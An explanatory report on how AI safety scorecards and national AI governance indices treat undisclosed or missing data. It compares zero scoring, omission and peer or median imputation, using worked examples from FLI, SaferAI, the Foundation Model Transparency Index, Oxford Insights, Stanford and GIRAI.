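# How Missing Data and Weighting Shape AI Safety Scorecards and AI Governance Rankings

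## What the scorecards measure and how a composite score is built

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating of AI companies that combines many separate observations into one score, grade or rank. A country index does the same for nations, rating how well a country governs AI or how well placed it is to build and use AI. Each item that a scorecard or index measures is an indicator, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release or the number of AI patents in a country. Authors usually group their indicators into domains (sometimes called "dimensions" or "pillars") and combine the results into a single number, the composite score.

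Ratings of countries came before ratings of AI companies. In *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira traces country ratings to 2017, when the computer scientist Yoav Shoham called for researchers to track developments in AI systematically. Stanford University published its first AI Index report late that year. Lawmakers already use the newer company ratings. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the first edition of their index, from October 2023, informed the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act.

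Much of the evidence these ratings need is not public or does not exist. Companies keep test results to themselves, and many countries collect few statistics on AI. Raters therefore have to decide how to fill the gaps. They also have to convert different kinds of measurements to one scale, weight them and add them up. Any of these choices can change which company or country ranks first.

### What each rating measures

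The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rated the safety practices of nine companies in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators are benchmark results, such as a model's score on Stanford's HELM Safety tests. Some are plain facts, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and many call for judgement, such as the quality of a whistleblowing policy. FLI gathered evidence until June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts then read the evidence and graded each company in each domain. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3), and the French company Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

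SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates companies' written safety commitments. After a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, twelve companies published "frontier AI safety frameworks", policies on how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that a documented commitment may not match what a company does, and that their scores record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

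The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures only disclosure. Developed by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, it lists 100 things that a developer of large AI models could make public, from its sources of training data to its policy on deleting users' data. A company gets a point for each one it discloses in enough detail. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A high score does not mean that a company is safe, because the index does not judge what is disclosed. For example, a developer that reports very high energy use earns the same point as one that reports low use.

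The fourth company rating, AI Lab Watch, is a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who has not maintained it since September 2025. It gave companies percentage scores for their safety efforts. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One of the site's designers defended the numbers because they help people find the parts worth reading. A reader wanted the percentages removed and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Both had a point, because percentages are useful for seeing where companies differ but are a poor measure of how safe any of them is.

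The country ratings differ from one another at least as much. Puerta Pereira sorts them into two families, one covering the development and adoption of AI and the other covering governance, ethics and democratic values. A few ratings belong to both. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, in the first family, compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, including research papers, private investment, job postings and supercomputers. According to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the United States has ranked first every year since 2018, although small countries such as Singapore rise to the top when users adjust the figures for population. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. By Puerta Pereira's count, the 2024 edition of its index combined 40 indicators for 188 countries. Many of the indicators, such as broadband quality and spending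 on research, have no specific connection to AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched its own index in February 2026. OECD (2026) describes it as a measure of national AI capabilities and of progress in carrying out the organisation's AI Recommendation, a set of principles and policy advice for governments. The index covers OECD member countries using 28 indicators in five policy areas.

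Two indices concentrate on governance. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa released the second edition of one, the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), on July 8, 2026. It compares 135 countries (Financial Nigeria, *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*). In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) start from human rights. They look for laws, government programmes and civil society activity on topics such as children's rights and public procurement, and add background conditions such as the rule of law. They lower a country's final score if its government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

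A team in Beijing produces the AGILE Index with Chinese state funding. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 40 countries on 43 indicators, on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. One of the index's four pillars therefore measures research, infrastructure and industry, so a larger AI sector raises a country's governance score. In 2025, China replaced the United States at the top. The team attributed the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

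| Rating | Publisher | Subject | Latest edition | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practice of 9 companies | July 2026 | 37 |
| Framework ratings | SaferAI | Published commitments of 12 companies | 2025 | 65 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford and other universities | Disclosure by 13 companies | December 2025 | 100 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Safety efforts of AI companies | No upkeep since September 2025 | – |
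| AGILE Index | Center for Long-term AI and partners, Beijing | AI governance and development in 40 countries | July 2025 | 43 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | Human rights-based AI governance in 135 countries | July 2026 | 38 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | Readiness to use AI in public services | 2025 | 40 (2024 edition) |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | Strength of AI activity in 36 countries | 2024 | 42 |
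| OECD.AI Index | OECD | Progress on the OECD AI Recommendation | February 2026 | 28 |

The meaning of missing information depends on what a scorecard measures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but Wan and colleagues found that it did not do so in 2025. A transparency index measures disclosure, so a zero on those indicators is correct. In an index of environmental impact built from the same evidence, a zero would wrongly imply that AI21 Labs used no electricity to train its model.

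SaferAI's ratings resemble the transparency index in this respect. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for the involvement of internal auditors because their frameworks contain no commitment to involve them. A zero is a fair reading of the framework, even if the company has internal auditors.

Missing data on safety practice is harder to interpret. A company that publishes no "human uplift trials" (experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous) may never have run any, or may have run them and kept the results private. FLI wants to know which, but often can't tell from the public record. For national capacity, zero is usually the least plausible value for a missing figure. A country with no figure for AI job postings almost certainly has some AI jobs that nobody has counted.

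### From raw evidence to a rank

The standard guide to building composite scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It is a general guide that economists and statisticians use for indices on subjects such as innovation, competitiveness and sustainability. It divides the work into ten stages, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. The treatment of missing data comes early, before anyone puts the indicators on a common scale or weights them.

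1. The authors decide what they want to measure and choose indicators for it. This already shapes the scores. The FMTI's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, after the team had revised its indicators. As Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, the revision raised the bar for several of them, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and not from more secretive companies.
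2. They choose whom to rate. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13.
3. They collect evidence from public documents, official statistics or questionnaires. For the FMTI, most companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers searched for the information themselves in the case of six others.
4. They turn the evidence into a value for each indicator. Stelling and colleagues did this 780 times, once for each pair of company and criterion, and published a quotation and their reasoning for every score.
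5. They deal with the gaps. They can give a missing value the lowest possible score, estimate it or leave it out.
6. They convert the indicators to a common scale, a step known as normalisation. Nobody can sensibly add a number of patents to a percentage of households. A simple method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the others a proportional place in between. One extreme value can then squeeze all the other countries together near the bottom, which is why some authors adjust such outliers first.
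7. They weight the indicators, add them up and sort the totals into ranks, tiers or letter grades.

Careful authors then repeat the calculation with different choices to see how much the ranking changes, as Adeleke and colleagues do in a separate statistical assessment of GIRAI.

FLI's method has fewer steps. Its seven expert reviewers go straight from the evidence to a grade for a whole domain, choosing the weights at their own discretion. FLI averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. The reviewers use their judgment for much of what a country index does with formulas. They can consider context that no formula would include, but an outsider cannot trace how much any one missing document lowered a company's grade.

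For most of the other ratings, step seven comes down to a weighted average:

$$S_c = w_1 x_{c1} + w_2 x_{c2} + \dots + w_n x_{cn}$$

Here $S_c$ is the composite score of company or country $c$, $x_{c1}$ is its normalised score on the first indicator, and $w_1$ is the weight of that indicator. The weights add up to 1, so with equal weights the formula is an ordinary average.

Many authors apply the formula in layers. Oxford Insights' 2024 edition took the plain average of the indicators in each dimension, then of the dimensions in each pillar, then of the three pillars. Even with equal weights in each layer, indicators can count differently toward the total. The existence of a national AI strategy was the only indicator in one of the government pillar's four dimensions, so it made up one twelfth of a country's total. Research spending was one of five indicators in one of the technology pillar's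 three dimensions, so it made up one forty-fifth.

An indicator's weight also limits how far a missing value can move the composite score. If the indicator runs from 0 to 100, the limit is 100 times its weight. On the FMTI, which has 100 indicators, one unknown can change the score by at most one point out of 100. In Oxford Insights' index, a missing value for a country's strategy could change it by more than eight. Missing values rarely occur alone. For example, a company that doesn't disclose information about its training data leaves a whole group of indicators empty, and the effects add up.

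### Why the reason for a gap matters

Statisticians sort missing data by cause. The scheme they use goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, and the *Handbook* uses it too.

Data are "missing completely at random" when the cause of the gap is unrelated to any value in the data set, recorded or missing. Suppose a server fault destroys one company's answers to a survey about its safety practices. The fault could have hit any company, so the surviving answers are not skewed towards good or bad companies. Averaging them introduces no systematic error, although the result is less precise.

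Data are "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on observed data. Poorer countries, for example, may lack figures on AI hiring because their statistical offices have small budgets. Each country's income is known, so if countries of similar income have similar AI job markets whether or not they report figures, a missing figure can be estimated fairly from countries at the same income level, but not from all countries together. In the AGILE Index, high-income countries averaged 48 for AI development and the middle-income group 24, so a worldwide average would overstate AI development in most poorer countries.

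The hardest case is data "missing not at random", where the value itself is the reason for the gap. For example, a company might test whether its model helps novices make a biological weapon, get an alarming result and decide not to publish it. Other companies' published results are a poor guide to the missing one, because companies with reassuring results are the most likely to publish. The *Handbook* warns that no statistical test can establish from the data alone whether values are missing for this reason. Someone has to judge that from outside knowledge of who had a reason not to publish.

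Five of the nine companies returned FLI's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They also took the top five places in the ranking, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.88 to 0.87. If the five had been picked at random, they would have matched the top five only once in 126 times, so the data are almost certainly not missing completely at random. The pattern does not prove that the other four had something to hide, because a small firm with nobody to fill in forms can leave the same gaps. Answering the survey gave the reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that a company's effort strongly affects its score.

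### One gap, two winners

Suppose a scorecard has three equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. Company A scores 80 and 60 on the first two and has published nothing on the third. Company B scores 60 on all three, so its composite score is 60.

| Treatment of A's missing value | Value in the gap | A's score | B's score | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | 0 | 46.7 | 60 | B |
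| Leaving the value out | none | 70 | 60 | A |
| Peer imputation, with B as the peer | 60 | 66.7 | 60 | A |

The companies' conduct is the same in every row, and only the treatment of A's missing value changes. Zero scoring gives the missing value the lowest possible score. Leaving it out averages A's two known scores, which gives the same result as filling the gap with A's own average of 70. Peer imputation fills the gap with a typical value from other companies. Here that is B's score, because B is the only other company.

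If A's true third score is $x$, its composite score is $(140 + x)/3$, which is above 60 whenever $x$ is above 40. The ranking therefore depends on whether the unknown score is above or below 40. Zero scoring in effect assumes that it is below 40. The other two treatments assume that it is above 40, based on either A's scores on the other indicators or A's presumed similarity to B.

Which treatment is sensible depends on why the value is missing and what the scorecard measures. If a server fault lost A's answer, an estimate of 60 or 70 is reasonable and A probably belongs in first place. If A had a result of 20 and withheld it, its true score is 53.3, and two of the three treatments rank the wrong company first. The third indicator could also record only whether a company has published a test result, as an indicator in a transparency index might. In that case A scores zero on it, no value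 is missing, and B comes first.

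## How company scorecards score what companies do not disclose

When a company has not published information, raters can score it as zero, let a reviewer judge what the omission means, or leave the company out of the ranking. The three main company ratings combine these three rules in different ways, and they often treat a missing fact differently from an uncooperative company.

| Rating | A practice the company has not disclosed | A company that does not take part |
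|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | No point, unless the company explains who holds the information | The researchers write its report themselves or leave it out |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | 0% on that criterion | Scored from its published framework; no score if there is none |
| AI Safety Index | Each reviewer decides | Graded on public evidence, with the unanswered survey noted |

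The choice matters for a company like Mistral, which promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework but had not done so when SaferAI and FLI rated the industry. Mistral came last on FLI's index and third from last on the FMTI, with 18 points out of 100. It does not appear in SaferAI's ranking, where last place went to Cohere, which did publish a framework.

### A point for each disclosure

Two members of the FMTI team independently scored the 13 companies on all 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average.

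Many zeros in the drafts therefore arose because the scorers had overlooked or misread a disclosure, or because the company had not yet published something it was willing to disclose when asked. For the six companies that submitted nothing, the researchers searched websites, model documentation and regulatory filings, and ran an AI agent on the same task. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed on about 8. The team combined both sets of findings before scoring. A rater who relied on either search alone would probably have entered some zeros for information that companies had published.

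Some indicators require facts that a company does not have. A developer that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity a training run used, because only the cloud provider can measure it. Since 2025 the team has given the point to a company that states it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. The team generally also gives the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the company is clear about the contract. A company can also earn credit by stating that it does not do something. In the 2024 edition several developers disclosed for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data, which the researchers counted as new information.

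A company can earn as many points for explaining why data is missing as for publishing it. Writer, a US company that sells AI models to businesses, earned all five points for data on how people use its model, although no company on the index published detailed statistics on the amount of use. Writer probably got full marks because it explained that its business customers hold much of this information.

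A company that refuses to answer gets no points, even if it gives reasons. Google acknowledged on 30 indicators that it does not publish the information, and sometimes gave a reason, for example that figures on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Amazon acknowledged the same on 33 indicators. On 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry is a single sentence about protecting proprietary information.

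### Who wrote the report

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own transparency reports for the 2025 edition of the index. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request, and a template that gave an example of a good answer for every indicator. The index's researchers wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the index, publishes all 13 reports side by side.

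The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1 points and the other six averaged 25.0. Part of the difference arises because a company can use its report to publish things that no outsider could find, such as how it organises the teams that build its model. This matters most for the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing power. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. The share was 17% for indicators about the model and 22% for those about its release and use.

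The 29-point gap can't all be attributed to writing a report, because companies chose whether to write one, and those that agreed may already have been more open. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a report cannot affect because the evidence must already be public, such as whether anyone can download the model and whether it has published terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators and the rest scored 3.5, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. The comparison is rough, with only six indicators and 13 companies, but it suggests that a good part of the difference existed before any company wrote a report.

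The two groups also differ in what they sell. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which want to know more about a model than most consumers do. All three wrote their own reports, but the other four companies that did so (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36.5. Anthropic, whose report the researchers wrote, scored 46, higher than any of those four.

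Score changes since 2024 point the same way. Every company wrote its own report that year, but Anthropic and Mistral then stopped. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37, though Mistral had also replaced the openly available model in its 2024 entry with a closed one. Google and Meta kept writing their own reports, and their scores still fell by 6 and 29 points. Anthropic's drop is also hard to interpret because its staff worked closely with the researchers after seeing the draft scores. A company that neither wrote a report nor responded to the draft would presumably have done worse.

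The FMTI team also did not score ten of the companies it contacted. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Baidu were among those that declined to take part, and Stability AI never replied. One company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. xAI and Midjourney submitted no reports either, but the researchers scored them anyway, xAI because it is a leading developer and Midjourney as the example of an image model. Both got 14 points. Not submitting a report therefore put xAI at the bottom of the table but did not hurt Microsoft, which was left out.

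### Scoring only what is in the framework

SaferAI's researchers score each of their 65 criteria at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion that the company's framework does not mention gets 0%. A bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and a partial treatment with few details gets 25%. The steps are closer together at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think the difference between no mention and a passing mention needs more precision than differences in the middle. They also mark down vague wording, so a company that "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that promises to pause it.

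When SaferAI first rated companies in 2024, it used everything they had published, including research papers and the documentation that accompanies new models. It now uses only their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a paper may describe something the company did once. They give the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find unexpected dangers) in a 2022 paper. If its current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, large companies publish far more than small ones, so counting everything could favour them. Third, model documentation varies so much in depth, even within one company, that it is difficult to score consistently.

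The narrower scope makes scoring more consistent, but a public practice can now count as missing and score zero because the company described it in a document that isn't rated. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, and to Google DeepMind's looser phrasing. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with a much smaller research record, comes third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42's score may be fair to the document, but it shows how much careful drafting can raise a company's rating when only documents are rated.

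SaferAI does not score companies that have no framework. Six of them had promised one at the Seoul summit: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise and published no framework. Leaving these companies unscored seems inconsistent with the rule for individual criteria, which gives a company 0% for audits if its framework omits internal audits. A company with no framework avoids a 0% on all 65 criteria. If SaferAI gave these eight companies 0% overall, Cohere would move from last of 12 to 12th of 20, and the median score would fall from 18% to 10.5%.

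SaferAI's choice to score only published frameworks suits its question, which is what those frameworks commit companies to. The paper also lists the companies that failed to publish one. But the table is a poor guide for comparing companies, because it leaves out those that did least.

FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains and grades every company. In that domain, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for having no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have none but got a D-, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams. xAI, which published a framework, got a D. A company without a framework can thus get an F, a D- or no score at all, depending on who rates it and what else the rater considers.

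### Desk research and a survey

The Future of Life Institute uses a much wider range of sources. Its staff collect companies' technical documentation, research papers, policies and blog posts, along with company leaders' interviews and testimony. They add benchmark results, reports by independent research groups and news coverage, which is important because journalists uncover practices that companies have not disclosed. The staff sort this material into a set of grading sheets for each domain, and the reviewers work from those sheets.

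FLI emailed the companies a survey on April 20, 2026, to fill some of the remaining gaps. The survey has about 35 questions, mostly multiple choice. Nearly half are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. Companies may skip questions, and FLI publishes the answers in full.

Meta does not publish its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in its survey response. It said the policy protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff, allows anonymous reports, and covers violations of the company's safety framework. FLI's report calls the quality scores for the policy "reasonable", although Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it lowered the grade. If DeepSeek had an identical unpublished policy, the reviewers would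 not have seen it, because DeepSeek did not answer the survey.

A company that does not answer the survey can lose points a second time, because taking part is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. Reviewers set their own weights, so the size of the penalty is unknown. If they had weighted the ten indicators equally, full marks rather than none on this one would have added about 0.07 points to the overall score. Z.ai, which answered, finished fifth, 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, so their order could easily depend on survey participation.

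The survey does not explain the whole ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead by wide margins, and they also publish much more than the others. Answering the survey helps a company little if its answers contain little information. Asked about whistleblowing, Z.ai reported only that nothing had changed since the previous year, and it got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- without replying. xAI missed the survey for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. However, reviewers had other reasons to give xAI low grades, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

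The reviewers disagree about how to interpret missing evidence. For the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The grading scale gives them little help. In the risk assessment domain, for example, FLI defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." A company that has assessed its risks in private does not fit that description, but the scale has no grade for "unknown", so a reviewer who has seen no evidence is likely to give a grade near the bottom.

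### What Chinese law adds to the evidence

Chinese companies publish few voluntary commitments, which FLI thinks may partly reflect the way China regulates AI. Reviewers used to American companies might assume that a company without a published policy has no safeguards. The grading sheets therefore include a section, kept from the previous edition, that explains what companies in China are required to do. It separates binding national laws from local rules, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and describes how each is enforced in practice. For example, regulators refer to some voluntary standards when they check whether a company has complied with the law.

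Each domain has a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. In effect, FLI sometimes uses the law to fill a gap in a company's disclosures. For watermarking of AI-generated text, FLI enters "Yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because a 2025 national standard requires labels and the government enforces it. It enters "None found" for Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, whose evidence has to come from the companies themselves. Relying on the law is reasonable when the state actively enforces the rule, but it measures what companies must do rather than what anyone has seen them do.

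FLI makes a similar allowance for a voluntary reporting scheme run by the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Six companies had submitted nothing. FLI added a note to its sheet that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, which lets a reviewer treat the indicator as not applicable to them. The other three, Meta, xAI and Mistral, have no such note.

No binding national rule in China covers the extreme risks of the most advanced models, so the legal background offered little in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F. FLI also tells its reviewers that this background is context and sets no thresholds for grades. It concludes that the framework ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation, and recommends that both publish a full framework of their own.

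### Blank cells in the benchmark tables

Four of the nine indicators in FLI's current harms domain are results on safety benchmarks. All four are marked "Not available" for Meta's model, Muse Spark, while the other eight companies have an average score on each. FLI did not estimate the missing results or replace them with zeros, so each reviewer had to decide whether to ignore them or count them against Meta, which received a D-. The published comments on Meta concern child safety, including a jury finding of $375 million, and chatbots that acted as sexual companions. The reviewers seem to have relied mainly on that evidence. The results may be missing because the outside groups that maintain the benchmarks have not tested the model yet, rather than because Meta withheld them.

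A single missing result for Alibaba Cloud had a more measurable effect. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, averages the results of six tests, and a lower average is better. Alibaba Cloud has no result on the test of how well AI agents resist attacks and malicious instructions, so its average in FLI's table, 56.32, is the mean of the other five. Seven other companies have all six results, so we can compare where Alibaba Cloud would stand under other rules.

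| Treatment of the missing test | Value used | Alibaba Cloud's average | Place among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving it out, as in FLI's table | none | 56.32 | 5th |
| Peer imputation (mean of the other seven) | 71.67 | 58.88 | 6th |
| Zero scoring (worst possible result) | 100 | 63.60 | 7th |

Leaving the test out puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Google DeepMind, whose average is 57.70. With all six tests, Alibaba Cloud would stay ahead only if its missing result were below 64.6. Of the seven companies with a result, only Anthropic and OpenAI scored below 64.6, and Google DeepMind scored 68.0. The published average therefore makes Alibaba Cloud look slightly better, probably by accident. The effect on its final grade must be small, since this is one benchmark among several and the sheet marks the missing test "N/A".

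FLI interprets missing information in the company's favour on one indicator, which covers whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by downloading the model or training it further. If a company has published nothing on the subject, FLI assumes that neither is possible. This is a fair guess, because a company that offers customers such access has to tell them about it. Zero is therefore not always the natural score for a missing fact, and it is better to consider whether the company would have had to say something if the answer were different.

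### Secrecy and bad practice

The main argument for zero scoring is that outsiders cannot give credit for what they cannot see. FLI admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Giving credit for unpublished work would mean trusting companies on claims they have not made. Stelling and colleagues add that their criteria focus on practices they think companies ought to document publicly, which makes missing documentation itself a failure. Publishing a commitment can also give it legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

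Zero scoring also gives companies a reason to publish. For the 2024 FMTI, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House better security had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to disclosures made for the index. But the incentive has limits, as the number of companies that wrote reports for the FMTI fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025.

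The argument against zero scoring is that it confuses a secretive company with a careless one. FLI concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It partly avoids the problem by leaving out subjects on which companies disclose too little to be compared, such as how much they invest in protecting their models from theft. Stelling and colleagues expect some errors, because they may underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little about it, and overrate one that promises a lot and does not deliver. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Only an independent audit could show whether a company's practice is better or worse than its documents suggest.

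Scoring undisclosed information as zero is therefore a sound measure of accountability but a weak estimate of safety. A zero for DeepSeek is useful for judging whether the public can hold the company to any commitment. It is much less useful for judging how likely DeepSeek's models are to cause harm, because the company would get the same score with excellent private safeguards or none.

Companies sometimes show outsiders unpublished material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR material that the public had not seen, so METR could check the argument against evidence that scorecard researchers cannot find.

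Reviews of this kind could catch a problem that none of the three rules solves. If a company publishes an account of its safeguards that leaves out the unflattering parts, a rater would see no missing data and could record a value that is too high. Zero scoring does not correct this, because it penalises only companies that publish nothing on a subject.

FLI gives Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly because the company has committed to outside reviews of its risk reports. A rater who gives a zero to a company that refuses such reviews does not know whether that company's internal records are better or worse than Anthropic's.

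## How country indices estimate missing values

Zero is rarely a plausible value for a national statistic, so country indices usually estimate missing values. There are several ways to do this, and they err in different directions. Suppose that five countries, A to E, report how many of every 1,000 job adverts ask for AI skills. Country X, which is in the same region and income group as D and E, reported 15 last year but has no figure for this year.

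| Country | Group | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High income | 20 | 24 |
| B | High income | 16 | 20 |
| C | High income | 8 | 10 |
| D | Same region and income group as X | 5 | 8 |
| E | Same region and income group as X | 5 | 6 |
| X | – | 15 | missing |

### The median of all countries

Stanford's Vibrancy Tool fills each gap with the median, or middle value, of all countries for that indicator and year. For example, if the available figures are 6, 8, 10, 20 and 24, a country with no figure gets 10.

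The median suits AI statistics better than the average because a few countries often have much higher values than the rest. If five countries had private AI investment of $1, $2, $4, $10 and $83 billion, the average would be $20 billion, more than four of them have. The median would be $4 billion.

Like a worldwide average, the median usually gives poorer countries values that are too high. In the example, X's estimate of 10 is higher than the figures for both of its neighbours. For a major AI power, the estimate is too low. China had the second-highest private AI investment in 2023, after the United States. If that figure had been missing, the tool would have given China a mid-ranked country's investment.

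This method also ignores a country's earlier figures, so X would appear to fall from 15 to 10 even if its job market had not changed. Stanford's paper *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* acknowledges that year-to-year differences in the available data may complicate comparisons over time.

If no country has a figure for an indicator in some year, the team drops the indicator and shares its weight among the others in proportion to their existing weights. For example, if three indicators have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the last is missing everywhere, the other two weights become 6.25 and 3.75. This treats all countries alike, but the score then measures something slightly different from the year before.

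The researchers defend the median by arguing that more complex methods might introduce biases of their own. The median is also easy for outsiders to check. They limited gaps in advance by choosing indicators with wide coverage, and left out the share of businesses that use AI because the surveys covered too few countries. They also gave less weight to education and responsible AI, where international data were limited. This describes the 2024 version. In April 2026, Stanford HAI promised in *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026) an update of the tool by the end of the year.

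### The average of similar countries

Oxford Insights used a narrower comparison group in the 2024 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index. It filled most gaps with the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group, according to *Data Critique*, a review of the dataset on a University of California, Los Angeles website. Country X would get 7, the average of D and E.

The peer average is a better estimate than the worldwide median for a country that resembles its neighbours, but a worse one for a country well ahead of them. Here it cuts X's figure to less than half of last year's. Peer averages therefore underrate countries that outperform their region and overrate those that lag behind it.

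China shows how large the problem could be. In their report on the 2025 edition of Oxford Insights' index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) say that China's eighth place probably understates its abilities, partly because outsiders have little access to data on how it uses AI. Peer averages would not fix this. The World Bank classed China as an upper-middle-income country in 2024, so its peers would be countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which are much further from the frontier of AI.

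Peer groups can also be very small. In 2024, 11 countries, including the United States and Canada, had at least one gap that Oxford Insights could not fill because the country was alone in its group or the whole group lacked data. If North America counts as a separate region, as it does in the 2025 report, these two countries are each other's only peers. A missing Canadian figure would then take the American value, which would be far too high for most measures of AI activity.

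Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, examined the sources behind the 2022 edition. Its indicator for the quality of engineering degrees came from a ranking of 1,500 universities, in which South Africa and Egypt were the only African countries represented. If an index treated the other African countries' scores as missing and filled each one with the average of the country's peers, Botswana would get South Africa's score, because both are upper-middle-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa. But Botswana is absent because none of its universities made the list, so a low score would be closer to the truth, at least by that ranking's criteria.

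GIRAI also uses peer averages, but only for 15 of its 38 indicators. Those 15 indicators come from outside sources such as the World Bank and make up 30% of a country's score before any penalty. The others come from GIRAI's own survey. If its researchers find no policy framework on a topic, the country gets a zero for frameworks on that topic. This is reasonable because laws and national strategies are normally public and the researchers have looked for them.

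For the 15 outside indicators, Adeleke and colleagues follow a sequence of steps:

1. They check whether the same source has a figure from an earlier year.
2. If not, they take the average of countries in the same income group and the same small UN region, such as the Caribbean.
3. If there are no such countries, they widen the region, first to an area such as Latin America and the Caribbean and then to the whole continent, but keep the income group.

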